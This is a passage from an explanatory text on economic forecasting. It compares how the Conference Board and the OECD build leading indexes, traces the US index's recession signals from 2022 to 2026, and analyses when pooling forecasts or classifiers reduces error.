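Until 2001, the Conference Board also multiplied the sum of the contributions by a constant to make the leading index as volatile as the coincident one. It dropped this step because the scaling made no meaningful difference to the index's analytical value. Multiplying every change by the same number hardly affects when the index turns, but a forecaster who used a fixed threshold for the size of a fall would have had to reset that threshold after the change.

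Data for some components arrive after the index is due. To publish on time, the Conference Board estimates the missing values with autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past, and replaces the estimates when the data arrive. But a series' past is a poor guide to a sudden turn, so the estimates are likely to be least accurate when an early warning would be most useful.

### The US method on the running example

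Applying these steps to claims, orders and the spread requires a few more invented figures. Suppose the monthly change in claims has a standard deviation of 4%, the orders index has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the spread has a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The factors are then 0.097, 0.387 and 0.516. The trend adjustment is −0.06, and the index starts at 100.

| Month | Claims | Orders | Spread | Sum after trend adjustment | Index |
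|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | 100.0 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 100.7 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 101.8 |
| 4 | −0.54 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 101.9 |
| 5 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.09 | **102.0** |
| 6 | −0.58 | −0.15 | 0.26 | −0.54 | 101.4 |
| 7 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 101.7 |
| 8 | −0.63 | −0.31 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 100.8 |

The index peaks in month 5 and first falls in month 6, the same month the average danger score triggered its alarm. The spread adds to the index every month, even as it shrinks from 1.4 to 0.2 points. A falling spread counts as a warning immediately on the danger scale, but in an index built with the Conference Board's method, it keeps adding smaller amounts until it drops below zero.

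### How the OECD builds its index

The OECD publishes a separate index for each country. Gyomai and Guidetti explain that, besides a consistent lead and an economic reason for it, the OECD prefers components that cover a broad part of the economy, appear monthly and promptly, are little revised and have long records without breaks. It also tries to balance four types of indicator:

- early stages of production, such as new orders and construction approvals
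- series that respond quickly to the economy, such as hours worked and stocks of goods
- expectations, such as share prices and business surveys
- "prime movers", such as the money supply and foreign trade conditions

The OECD compares a candidate's turning points with those of GDP using both the mean and the median lead, because one unusual episode can distort the mean. It also finds the lead at which the two series are most closely correlated, and counts the candidate's missed and extra cycles. Finally, it tries several combinations of the remaining candidates and keeps the one that performs best.

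This is a search over past data, and the OECD recalculates the index's history when it changes the components. A back-test on that history therefore has the same hindsight problem that Diebold and Rudebusch found in the US index.

In its regular monthly calculation, the OECD first seasonally adjusts any series that the source has not already adjusted and converts quarterly series to monthly ones. It then uses software to detect three kinds of outlier, which it replaces with estimates: a single odd reading, a disturbance that fades over several months, and a permanent shift in level. A strike that closes factories for one month would therefore hardly affect the index, although it may be hard to distinguish a strike from the first month of a crisis.

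Next, the OECD runs the Hodrick-Prescott filter twice, once to remove the long-run trend and once to remove short-run noise. The aim is to keep cycles that last between 12 and 120 months. For a cycle of *τ* months, the share of its movement that the filter assigns to the trend is

trend share = 1 ÷ [1 + 4*λ*(1 − cos(2π/*τ*))²]

The OECD's FAQ on the index gives *λ* = 133,107.94 for the 120-month limit and *λ* = 13.93 for the 12-month limit. These values make the trend share exactly one half at each limit. The first pass discards the trend, and the second keeps it. The table shows how much of a cycle survives both passes, calculated by multiplying the shares kept by each pass.

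| Length of cycle | Share kept |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% |
| 12 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 94% |
| 60 months | 94% |
| 120 months | 50% |
| 240 months | 6% |

So the limits are gradual, and a cycle of eleven years still has a noticeable effect. These shares apply only in the middle of the record. For the latest months, the filter has the end-point problem described earlier, which the OECD tries to reduce by extending each series with short forecasts before filtering.

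The OECD then scales each filtered series by its mean absolute deviation and gives the components equal weights.

The OECD can delay some components before combining them so that their leads match. Suppose one indicator usually peaks 12 months before GDP and another 6 months before. In between, the first is falling while the second is still rising, so their average is nearly flat. If the OECD delays the first indicator by six months, both peak together and the composite has a clear peak. But the forecaster then sees the first indicator's warning six months late.

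The OECD calculates an index for a month only if at least 60% of the components are available, which means five out of eight. It averages the components' growth rates and links these averages into an index, so that a missing component doesn't cause a jump. Suppose two components stand at 104 and 98, with an average of 101. The next month, the first rises to 104.5 and the second is not yet available. Averaging the available levels would make the index jump to 104.5, but applying the first component's growth of 0.48% to the old average gives 101.5.

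In its usual published version, the OECD rescales the result to match the size of GDP's swings around its trend. The OECD also publishes a version that adds back GDP's trend, but this version comes out later because GDP figures are quarterly and are released more slowly than most of the components.

The main choices do not seem to have changed since the 2012 guide. In its answers, the OECD gives the same filter limits, the same 60% rule and GDP as the reference series. It combines countries into regions using weights based on each country's GDP in the previous year, adjusted for price differences.

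### What each design gives up

| Choice | Conference Board | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | matched to the coincident index | removed by a filter |
| Noise | no smoothing | mostly removed by a filter |
| Outliers | no separate step | replaced with estimates |
| Scale | standard deviation | mean absolute deviation |
| Weights after scaling | equal | equal |
| Different leads | left as they are | can be aligned |
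| Missing data | estimated from the component's past | left out, if 60% are present |

The OECD's filters produce a smooth series whose turning points are easy to see, but they also cause frequent revisions. The OECD says that every filter uses the whole series, so new data can change old values each month, and that the trend and smoothing filters cause the largest revisions. The US index has no such filter, so next month's figures do not alter the trend of earlier months. Its history still changes when its components are revised and when the Conference Board updates the standardisation factors. Because the index is not smoothed, its users have to judge for themselves whether a fall of 0.3% is noise.

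The two designs also suit forecasting different events. Because the OECD removes the trend, its index signals swings in output around that trend. When growth slows from 3% to 1%, output can fall below trend without a recession. A fall in the OECD's index would then be correct, but someone who wants a recession alarm would count it as a false positive. The US index keeps a trend, so a long and deep fall in it is closer to a forecast of shrinking activity, though the user still needs a rule for how long and how deep the fall must be.

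The OECD replaces outliers, which protects its index from freak readings better than the US method does. The US index has some protection because each component provides only a tenth of the index's typical movement, but a reading ten times the usual size can still outweigh all the others combined. An advantage of the US method is that extreme readings at the start of a real crisis enter the index at full size.

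Aligning the leads assumes they will stay stable. If the early indicator's lead shrinks from 12 months to 6 in the next cycle, delaying it by six months makes it coincide with GDP, so it gives no warning. The US index doesn't align the leads, so it turns less sharply, but a weakening early component can start to pull it down immediately.

### The 3Ds rule

The Conference Board uses what it calls the 3Ds rule to turn its index into an alarm. The name refers to the duration, depth and diffusion of a decline. The rule signals a recession when both of these conditions hold:

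- the six-month diffusion index is at or below 50
- the leading index's growth over six months, expressed as an annual rate, is below −4.3%

Diffusion here measures the share of components that are rising, so a low reading is bad. With ten components, five rising and five falling would give exactly 50 and meet the first condition. The six-month window accounts for duration, since one bad month usually cannot lower the index enough.

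To meet the second condition, the index has to fall by only about 2.2% in six months. If *g* is the change over six months, the annual rate is (1 + *g*)² − 1.

The Conference Board has moved this threshold by a few tenths of a point in recent years. Its 2025 releases used −4.1%, which corresponds to a six-month fall of 2.1%. These changes matter only in borderline cases. Some adjustment makes sense, because new standardisation factors change how far the index typically falls. But the Conference Board can also use past episodes to choose each new threshold, so the rule's record on past recessions partly reflects fitting to past data.

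In the running example, the 3Ds rule gives no alarm. By month 8, claims and orders are both worse than six months earlier, so diffusion is no higher than 33. But the positive spread has kept the index almost exactly where it was in month 2, so the depth condition fails. The average danger score would have raised its alarm two months earlier. If a recession follows, the 3Ds rule was slow, but if none does, the depth condition prevented a false alarm.

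### The long decline from 2022

The US index began to fall in the first half of 2022. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Index of Leading Economic Indicators Continues to Decline in October* reports its eighth consecutive monthly fall, which left the index 2.7% lower than a year earlier. The coincident index was 2.1% higher than a year earlier and still rising. The ratio of the coincident index to the lagging index, which some analysts treat as another leading indicator, had been falling for almost a year, so it gave the same false warning.

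The decline then deepened. In its release for November 2023, the Conference Board reported that the index's annual growth had been around −8% since the first quarter of that year. Share prices were the only component of the leading index that contributed positively that month, but all four components of the coincident index rose. The Conference Board still relied on its leading index and forecast a short, shallow recession for the first half of 2024.

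No recession came. Although the index was still falling in February 2024, the Conference Board withdrew the signal that month because six of the ten components had made positive contributions over the previous six months, which put diffusion above 50.

A slightly stricter threshold would not have prevented this false alarm, because an annual decline of 8% is nearly twice the rule's limit. The labour-market rules that gave alarms in 2023 and 2024 used different data, and a later section covers them.

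### The signal of 2025

The rule signalled a recession again in the spring of 2025. The Conference Board announced the signal with the May figures, after revising April's fall to a larger one. This revision helped push the six-month decline past the threshold, so a forecaster testing the rule on today's data could date the signal earlier than anyone saw it at the time.

This time the Conference Board did not forecast a recession. It expected tariffs to slow the economy and GDP to grow by 1.6% in 2025. The July figures still triggered the signal, according to the release reprinted by the blog *Economy*, and the Conference Board again projected slower growth without a recession.

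The Conference Board reported in February 2026 that the index fell 2.8% in the first half of 2025 and 1.2% in the second. The annual rates are about −5.5% and −2.4%, so only the first is below the threshold. RISMedia (2026), a news service for estate agents, reports that six-month growth had not crossed the threshold since August 2025.

The alarm had some basis, because the economy barely grew for half of 2025. In the Conference Board's figures for April 2026, the coincident index fell by 0.1% between April and October 2025, then rose by 0.8% over the next six months. After the annual revision, the June release showed a rise of 0.2% between May and November 2025. This was a weak stretch, but the NBER has not dated a recession.

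The NBER is now unlikely to announce that a recession began in the first half of 2025, because its longest delay in announcing a peak since 1980 was 12 months. It could still announce within the usual delay that one began in early 2026, but that is improbable because the coincident index grew in those months.

The Conference Board followed its index's recession signal in 2023 and was wrong, then overruled it in 2025 and was right. Two episodes are too few to show that its economists' judgement is better than the rule, but they do show that the organisation with the most experience of the index doesn't automatically forecast a recession when the index signals one.

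### The 2026 revision and the latest figures

Every year the Conference Board recalculates the history of its indexes with revised data and new standardisation factors. In 2026 it moved this benchmark revision from January to June so that the new factors could use data up to December 2025 instead of December 2024.

The revision changed the index's level by more than the index moves in most months. In the last release before the revision, the index for April 2026 was 97.4 (2016 = 100). In the Conference Board's June 2026 release, it was 99.3 for May after a 0.1% rise, which implies about 99.2 for April. The index's net fall since 2016 therefore shrank from 2.6% to about 0.8%. A change in level alone does not affect the 3Ds rule, which uses six-month growth. But the revision must have raised the index's growth in at least some periods since 2016, which could change the dates of past alarms.

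The index then stayed roughly level over the summer and autumn.

| Month in 2026 | Monthly change | Index |
|---|---|---|
| May | +0.1% | 99.3 |
| July | +0.2% | – |
| August | −0.1% | 99.5 |
| September | 0.0% | – |
| October | −0.3% | – |

The July and August figures come from the Conference Board's September 2026 release, and the flat September reading comes from dpa-AFX's *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Unchanged In September* (2026). BFM Bourse's *USA : Les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* confirms that the index fell in October. The October figure comes from Mark's *The economic data is improving, even with investors still bracing for trouble* (2026), which attributes the fall largely to weak building permits. Permits fell by 7.4% that month, when forecasters had expected a fall of 1.4% (Chinn, *Residential Investment Nowcasted Down*, 2026).

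The index rose by 0.1% over the six months to October, after falling by 0.6% in the previous six months, and was 0.5% lower than a year earlier. That is far from the 3Ds threshold. GDP also grew in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.2%. But Econbrowser points to a persistent gap between strong output and weaker labour market indicators, and notes that retail sales and consumption were almost flat over the latest two months.

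### Why the index fell without a recession

One explanation is that the index gives too much influence to manufacturing, which supplies four of the ten components but only about a tenth of US GDP. After the pandemic, households moved their spending from goods back to services, so factories could have a bad year while the rest of the economy grew. Because the index weights its components equally, a slump that weakens all four manufacturing series is counted four times, like the near-copies of jobless claims in the running example.

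Manufacturing cannot be the whole explanation, though. Its share of the economy had been small for years before 2022, and the index fell ahead of earlier recessions with much the same mix of components. In November 2023, only share prices contributed positively, so the weakness extended to housing, claims and consumer expectations. A smaller weight on manufacturing would have made the decline shallower, but probably would not have turned it into growth.

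The yield spread offers another explanation. The Federal Reserve raised short-term rates sharply in 2022 and 2023 to fight inflation, and long-term rates stayed lower because investors expected it to cut rates later. A negative spread caused by falling inflation need not mean that investors expect a recession. The spread's effect also lasted because the index uses its level each month. With an illustrative factor of 0.11, a spread that stays at −1.5 percentage points subtracts 0.165% from the index every month, or about 2% a year, even if financial conditions are no longer getting worse. That is substantial, but only about a quarter of an 8% annual decline.

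The spread also does little to explain the signal in 2025. When the Conference Board announced the signal, it blamed pessimistic consumers, weak manufacturing orders, rising jobless claims and fewer housing permits, while share prices supported the index. The spread had turned positive by December 2025, but the index still fell that month. RISMedia reports that the index's financial components were generally growing by then, while its other components were mostly declining.

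The pandemic may also have weakened the usual links between the components and the economy. Several components fell as they would before a recession, but the effects that usually follow were delayed or did not occur. Consumers were gloomy about high prices but kept spending, partly from savings they had built up in 2020 and 2021. Many employers had struggled to find workers and were slow to lay them off when orders fell. Rising interest rates discouraged new building, but builders still had unfinished homes to complete, so permits could fall well before construction jobs did.

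This account fits 2022 and 2023 better than 2025, when most of these supports had faded. It is also hard to test, because the index's history includes only one such pandemic. The manufacturing explanation is easier to check. A forecaster could recalculate the index with less weight on the four manufacturing components and see whether it still signalled the pre-2020 recessions. If it did, and the alarms of 2022–25 disappeared, the case for changing the weights would be stronger. But the forecaster would have chosen the new weights after seeing the false alarms, so only later recessions could provide a clean test.

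## When pooling forecasts or classifiers improves on a single one

The US leading index gave false signals when many of its components weakened together, because averaging cancels only errors that the members of a pool do not share. A formula shows how much error averaging can remove.

### How much error an average can remove

Suppose *n* forecasts of the same quantity are equally good. Their errors average zero and have a variance of *v*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of the plain average is

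*e* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) ÷ *n*

The variance of the sum contains *n* variances, each equal to *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = [*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] ÷ *n*² = *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v* ÷ *n*

Adding forecasts leaves the shared part, *rv*, unchanged and shrinks only the rest. With *v* = 1, *r* = 0.6 and five forecasts, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.68, and more forecasts cannot bring it below 0.6.

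| Forecasts in the average | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Pooling *n* forecasts achieves 1 − 1/*n* of the possible reduction, whatever their correlation, so two forecasts achieve half of it and three achieve two thirds. This fits an early study by Libby and Blashfield, in which most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts. Clemen (1989) cites that study in a review of more than 200 works on combining forecasts, along with Hogarth's advice to consult 6 to 20 forecasters, and more when they differ more. By the formula, 6 forecasters achieve 83% of the possible reduction and 20 achieve 95%. Extra forecasters help more when the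 correlation is low, because pooling can then remove more error.

The correlation *r* in the formula is between the forecasts' errors, not the forecasts. In the running example, the danger scores are highly correlated partly because all three respond to the same deterioration. Two perfect forecasts would have a correlation of 1 and no errors. A forecaster therefore needs a record of outcomes to estimate *r*.

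### Average error minus disagreement

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved a related result that holds for any set of forecasts, whether or not they are equally good. Let *y* be the outcome, *f*ᵢ the forecasts, *w*ᵢ weights that are not negative and add up to one, and *F* the weighted average of the forecasts. Each forecast's error has two parts:

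*f*ᵢ − *y* = (*f*ᵢ − *F*) + (*F* − *y*)

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average over all forecasts gives

sum of *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *y*)² = sum of *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)² + 2(*F* − *y*) × sum of *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*) + (*F* − *y*)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a weighted average cancel when they have the same weights. Rearranging the rest gives

(*F* − *y*)² = sum of *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − sum of *w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)²

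or, in words,

ensemble error = average error − disagreement

Suppose the truth is 1 and three forecasts are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The ensemble forecast is their average, 0.7. The squared errors of the three forecasts are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117. Their squared distances from 0.7 are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.027. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 0.117 − 0.027 = 0.09.

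The best member has a squared error of just 0.01. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the average member, but not on the best one. All three forecasts here were too low, so averaging could not cancel their errors. If they had been 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, their average would have been exactly right. The guarantee is still useful when we cannot tell which member is best, because picking one at random has an expected squared error equal to the members' average squared error.

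A forecaster can calculate the disagreement before the outcome is known. Since the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. If the forecasts disagree widely, some of them must therefore be badly wrong. Close agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

Making the members disagree on purpose can make each of them less accurate. By the identity, it reduces the ensemble's error only when the added disagreement outweighs the members' loss of accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks on 200 examples of a simple function. In one version, they withheld a different set of 40 examples from each network so that the networks would learn different things. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network was trained on all 200 examples. In other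 experiments, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

The theorem also applies to probabilities, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It does not apply to votes, so a majority can do worse than its average member, as in the earlier example with low detection rates.

### Three different benefits

People who recommend pooling often promise lower average error, fewer very bad results and a steadier signal. Each of these benefits needs separate evidence. A pool can have the same average error as its best member but fewer very bad results, which a central bank might value more than a small gain in accuracy. A pool can also produce a signal that stays steady when it should be rising.

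Because the Krogh-Vedelsby identity holds in every period, the pool's squared error cannot exceed that of its worst member. Pooling therefore protects a forecaster against having picked that member, but not against a month in which every member is badly wrong.

The variance formula also shows how steady the pooled forecast is from month to month. If the monthly changes in each member's forecast have variance *v* and a correlation of *r* between members, the changes in the average of *n* members have variance *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v* ÷ *n*. The same holds for changes caused by data revisions. But when a statistical agency revises a series that every member uses, all the forecasts are likely to move together, so *r* is high and pooling helps little.

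### Forecasting competitions

Forecasting competitions are good evidence on average error because they cover many series and score every entry the same way. The first M competition, in the early 1980s, included two combinations, a plain average and a weighted one, and covered 1,001 series. Both combinations did well compared with the individual methods, and the plain average did better than the weighted one. Clemen considers it more important that the combinations performed well for most types of series.

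*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the less accurate entries were also combinations. The benchmark results are more informative. The benchmark was a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing: simple, Holt's, and a variant of Holt's whose trend flattens out. None of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat it, and only one of them beat a seasonally adjusted forecast that carries the latest value forward.

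The most accurate entry was a hybrid of statistical and machine learning techniques. Its error was almost 10% lower than that of the benchmark, a simple average, which performed well but was not the best available method. These results concern average error, so they do not show whether a combination would have avoided the worst misses on a particular series, or how much its forecasts would have changed after a revision.

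Clemen's review describes the literature up to 1989 as almost unanimous that combining forecasts improves accuracy. But the review catalogued research rather than critically assessing it, and Qian and colleagues' suspicion of publication bias applies to that literature too. Some early critics also objected that if combining a model with another one improves its forecasts, the model must have been wrong, and the forecaster should look for a better one. That is sound advice when the record is long enough to find a better model, but with eight recessions to learn from, a forecaster may be unable to correct any of the models even knowing that all of them are wrong.

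### Deaths from COVID-19

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a stricter test because teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. The forecasts covered the United States as a whole, the 50 states and four other jurisdictions. One was the Hub's ensemble, and another was a baseline that projected the latest weekly figure forward.

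Each forecast gave a set of ranges as well as a central value. The score for a range is its width plus a penalty for missing the outcome, and lower scores are better. For example, suppose a range of 40 to 60 deaths should contain the outcome half the time, and 30 people die. The width is 20, and the outcome is 10 below the range. The penalty is four times that distance, or 40, so the score is 60. The researchers combined the scores for all the ranges and adjusted them for the difficulty of each team's forecasts.

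| Forecast | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 50% range | Outcomes inside 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes, the best single model | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm, the next best | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Median of the 26 individual models | 0.89 | 39.5% | 77.5% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

The ensemble's error was 31% lower than the median model's but only 3% lower than the best model's. The 3% gain is more impressive, because some gain over the average member is almost automatic. When an ensemble averages the ends of its members' ranges, its score cannot be worse than their average score. The Hub averaged forecasts this way until July 2020, then switched to medians, which don't have this guarantee.

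The ensemble was also more consistent than any single model. It was the only forecast to beat the baseline in every location, and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of the outcomes it predicted. But it gave the best forecast for a particular place and week less often than any other model. An average is rarely the most extreme forecast, so it is rarely the closest when the outcome is extreme.

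This consistency did not extend to turning points. Cramer and colleagues found that the individual models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling, as did the ensemble. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Its four-week forecasts were at their worst in early December 2020, when people needed warning of the winter wave, and 15 of 26 other models did better.

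Pooling did not guarantee a good score either. The model epiforecasts-ensemble1 had the highest relative error, 3.17. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time, so a few very large misses probably account for much of its score.

### Banking crises

Holopainen and Sarlin (2016), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, tested pools of classifiers on a problem closer to a recession alarm. They used quarterly data for 15 European Union countries from 1976 to 2014, with 15 systemic banking crises. The classifiers had to identify quarters that came 5 to 12 quarters before a crisis. There were 12 methods, from a threshold on a single indicator to neural networks, and four ways of pooling them:

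- the plain mean of the methods' crisis probabilities
- a mean weighted by each method's performance on past data
- a majority vote
- the single method with the best performance on past data

They scored each method by relative usefulness, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than ignoring the model. They weighted a missed pre-crisis quarter four times as heavily as a false alarm.

Holopainen and Sarlin tested the pools in two ways. For cross-validation, they split the data at random into ten parts, then repeatedly fitted the methods on nine parts and tested them on the remaining one. In a real-time exercise starting in 2005, they fitted the methods each quarter using only earlier data. They repeated each exercise 500 times with different random splits or samples to see how much the results depended on the data used for fitting.

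| Method | Cross-validation, average of 500 runs | Real-time exercise, single run | Real-time exercise, average of 500 runs | Standard error of the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 88% | 77% | 67% | 6 points |
| Plain mean | 83% | 79% | 64% | 5 points |
| Best method on past data | 84% | 81% | 56% | 10 points |
| Majority vote | 88% | 74% | 29% | 10 points |
| Neural network | 90% | 76% | 39% | 14 points |
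| Nearest neighbours | 92% | 78% | 37% | 13 points |
| Logit regression | 54% | 48% | 20% | 14 points |

In cross-validation, the best single methods beat every pool, but this test overstates the performance of methods that can memorise the data. The nearest-neighbours method classifies a quarter by finding the two most similar quarters in its training data. With a random split, these may be the quarters just before and after it in the same country, so the method can identify a crisis when part of it is already in the training data.

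In the single real-time run, the pools and the best individual methods scored nearly the same. They differed greatly when the data used for fitting changed. Individual methods that had scored between 75% and 80% fell below 40%, while the two means stayed above 60% and varied much less between runs. This is the best evidence here that pooling makes results steadier, but it doesn't show how pools handle revisions to published figures, because the study used revised data throughout.

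The means achieved this partly by raising more alarms. On average, the plain mean caught 83 of 91 pre-crisis quarters, with 59 false alarms in 251 calm quarters. Nearest neighbours caught 54, with 9 false alarms. On these figures, the plain mean is better only if missing a pre-crisis quarter is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A forecaster who considered false alarms worse would also have set different thresholds, so the ranking could change again.

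The majority vote did much worse than the means because many methods missed about half of the pre-crisis quarters when fitted to resampled data. With a mean, Holopainen and Sarlin could choose a new threshold to suit the pooled probability.

The real-time exercise has other weaknesses. It mostly tests one event, the financial crisis of 2007–08, in several countries. The researchers also tuned the methods by cross-validation on data that included that crisis, and labelled quarters as pre-crisis before anyone could have known that a crisis would follow. When they removed these labels, the average usefulness of the pools fell from 77% to 67% and that of the individual methods from 46% to 32%. The pools kept their advantage, but the original scores overstated the usefulness of both.

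### Pools of pretrained models

The poor results of machine learning in M4 are now out of date. Since then, researchers have developed pretrained forecasting models, which are large neural networks that learn from many series and can forecast a new one without further training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three of them on GIFT-Eval, a large benchmark. All three had a lower overall error than every statistical model and conventionally trained neural network in the comparison.

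As single models improve, they become harder for a pool to beat, but a forecaster can pool the new models too. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (2025) selects pretrained models that suit a series and takes a plain average of their forecasts. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes an ensemble that learns separate weights for each stretch of data, using the approach that came second in the M4 forecasting competition.

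The clearest evidence of a gain comes from retail. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) tested pretrained models on three sets of sales data they had not been trained on. Combining each pretrained model with models of different designs lowered its average forecast error, even for the two that were strongest alone. Some of the gain may come from the quality of the added models rather than from pooling itself.

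Benchmarks can also make pretrained models look better than they are. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a review of 401 datasets used to test 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1% could change the measured percentage error by 8 to 29 points. To avoid this problem, the paper generates new artificial series and uses them to compare five pretrained models with classical methods. It considers both the average result and the worst result across different kinds of series. Only one model, Google's TimesFM-3, kept its worst result within bounds, and only for forecasts up to two years ahead.

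That is a reason not to choose a pretrained model by its average error alone, but it doesn't show that a pool would have a better worst case. Models trained on many of the same public series may make the same mistakes. There is not yet good evidence that pools of pretrained models give better warnings of rare events such as recessions.

The table sets out which benefit each body of evidence supports.

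| Evidence | Lower average error | Fewer very bad results | Steadier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | Yes, compared with most single methods | Not shown | Not shown |
| COVID-19 deaths | Yes, but only slightly compared with the best model | Across places, yes; at turning points, no | Accuracy was steadier; the study did not measure changes in the forecasts |
| Banking crises | Not in cross-validation; yes in the resampled real-time exercise | Fewer missed crises, but more false alarms than some methods | Yes, when the data used for fitting changed |
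| Retail sales | Yes, for every model tested | Not shown | Not shown |

None of these studies measured how much pooling reduces the effect of data revisions.

### When pooling fails

Pooling works best when the individual forecasts or classifiers are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, and the forecaster cannot reliably tell in advance which will be the best. It can fail when any of these conditions is missing.

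**Shared data or assumptions.** The variance formula assumes that errors average zero. If every member is too low by an amount *b*, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v* ÷ *n*

and adding members does nothing to reduce *b*². In the COVID-19 comparison, 24 of the 28 forecasts used data on cases, and only seven explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. This may help explain why so many models were late at the same turning points.

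**One clearly better member.** Suppose one forecast has an error standard deviation of 1, another has 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The plain average of the two has an error variance of 1.85, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone. Unequal weights can help, but they are hard to estimate from a short record, as the puzzle of equal weights shows. If there is good reason to expect the same member to stay ahead, the forecaster should use it alone.

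Adding three more forecasts like the weaker one raises the error variance to 2.22, and adding many more brings it close to 2.4. If the errors were independent, a pool of four weak forecasts and one good one would have an error variance of only 0.68, well below that of the good one alone. A weak forecast is therefore worth including if its errors differ enough from those of the others.

A forecaster can check this for each candidate. Suppose a pool of *n* equally weighted forecasts has an error variance of *P*. The candidate has an error variance of *v*, and its error has a covariance of *c* with the pool's error. Adding it with an equal weight lowers the pool's error variance if

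*v* + 2*nc* < (2*n* + 1)*P*

For the pool of five with a variance of 0.68, the right-hand side is 7.48. A candidate with independent errors therefore helps even if its error variance is 7. A candidate with an error variance of 2 makes the pool worse if its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of every existing member, because the left-hand side is then 10.5. These figures are usually estimates, so a candidate that barely passes may not be worth adding. Taking the median instead of the mean limits the damage that a few very inaccurate members can do.

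Correlations between forecast errors measured in calm times may not hold when a shock affects every forecast at once. Suppose five forecasts normally have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, but a pandemic or a financial crisis raises these to 4 and 0.95. The pool's error variance then rises from 0.68 to 3.84. That is only 4% lower than a single forecast's, compared with 32% in normal times, so pooling helps least when errors are largest. A forecaster who judged the pool's reliability from the calm years would be far too confident.

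### Why averaged probabilities can be too cautious

A probability forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, when a calibrated forecast gives an 80% chance of recession, a recession follows 80% of the time. The average of two calibrated forecasts is usually not calibrated.

Suppose an event happens in half of all periods. Two models rely on different evidence, and each gives a probability of either 80% or 20%. Both are calibrated, and they err independently in periods with the event and in periods without it. If the event is coming, the chance that both give 80% is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it isn't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When both models give 80%, the event therefore follows 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94% of the time.

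| Forecasts | Share of periods | Average forecast | How often the event follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

When two models' forecasts are based on independent evidence for an event, the combined evidence is stronger than either piece alone. An average of the forecasts cannot reflect this, because it can never exceed the higher forecast.

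The variance formula shows how general the problem is. Suppose *n* calibrated forecasts have the same variance *V* and any two have a correlation of *c*. The covariance between a calibrated forecast and the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so the average also has a covariance of *V* with the outcome. But the variance of the average is only *V* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *n*]. In a regression of the outcome on the average, the slope is therefore

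slope = 1 ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *n*]

This slope is above 1 unless the forecasts are identical, so outcomes vary more than the average forecast suggests. In the example, *c* is 0.36 and the slope is 1.47. When the average forecast is 80%, which is 30 points above one half, the event happens 94% of the time, which is 44 points above one half.

The average can be too cautious and still be more accurate than its members. Each model in the example has an expected squared error of 0.160, and their average has 0.131. Changing the average's 80% forecasts to 94% and its 20% forecasts to 6% would reduce the error to 0.118.

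For rare events, the effect can prevent an alarm. Suppose recessions follow 10% of periods and two models with independent evidence both give a probability of 40%. Each model's evidence multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. Together they raise the odds to 36:9, or a probability of 80%. The average of the two forecasts is still 40%, so an alarm set at 50% would not go off.

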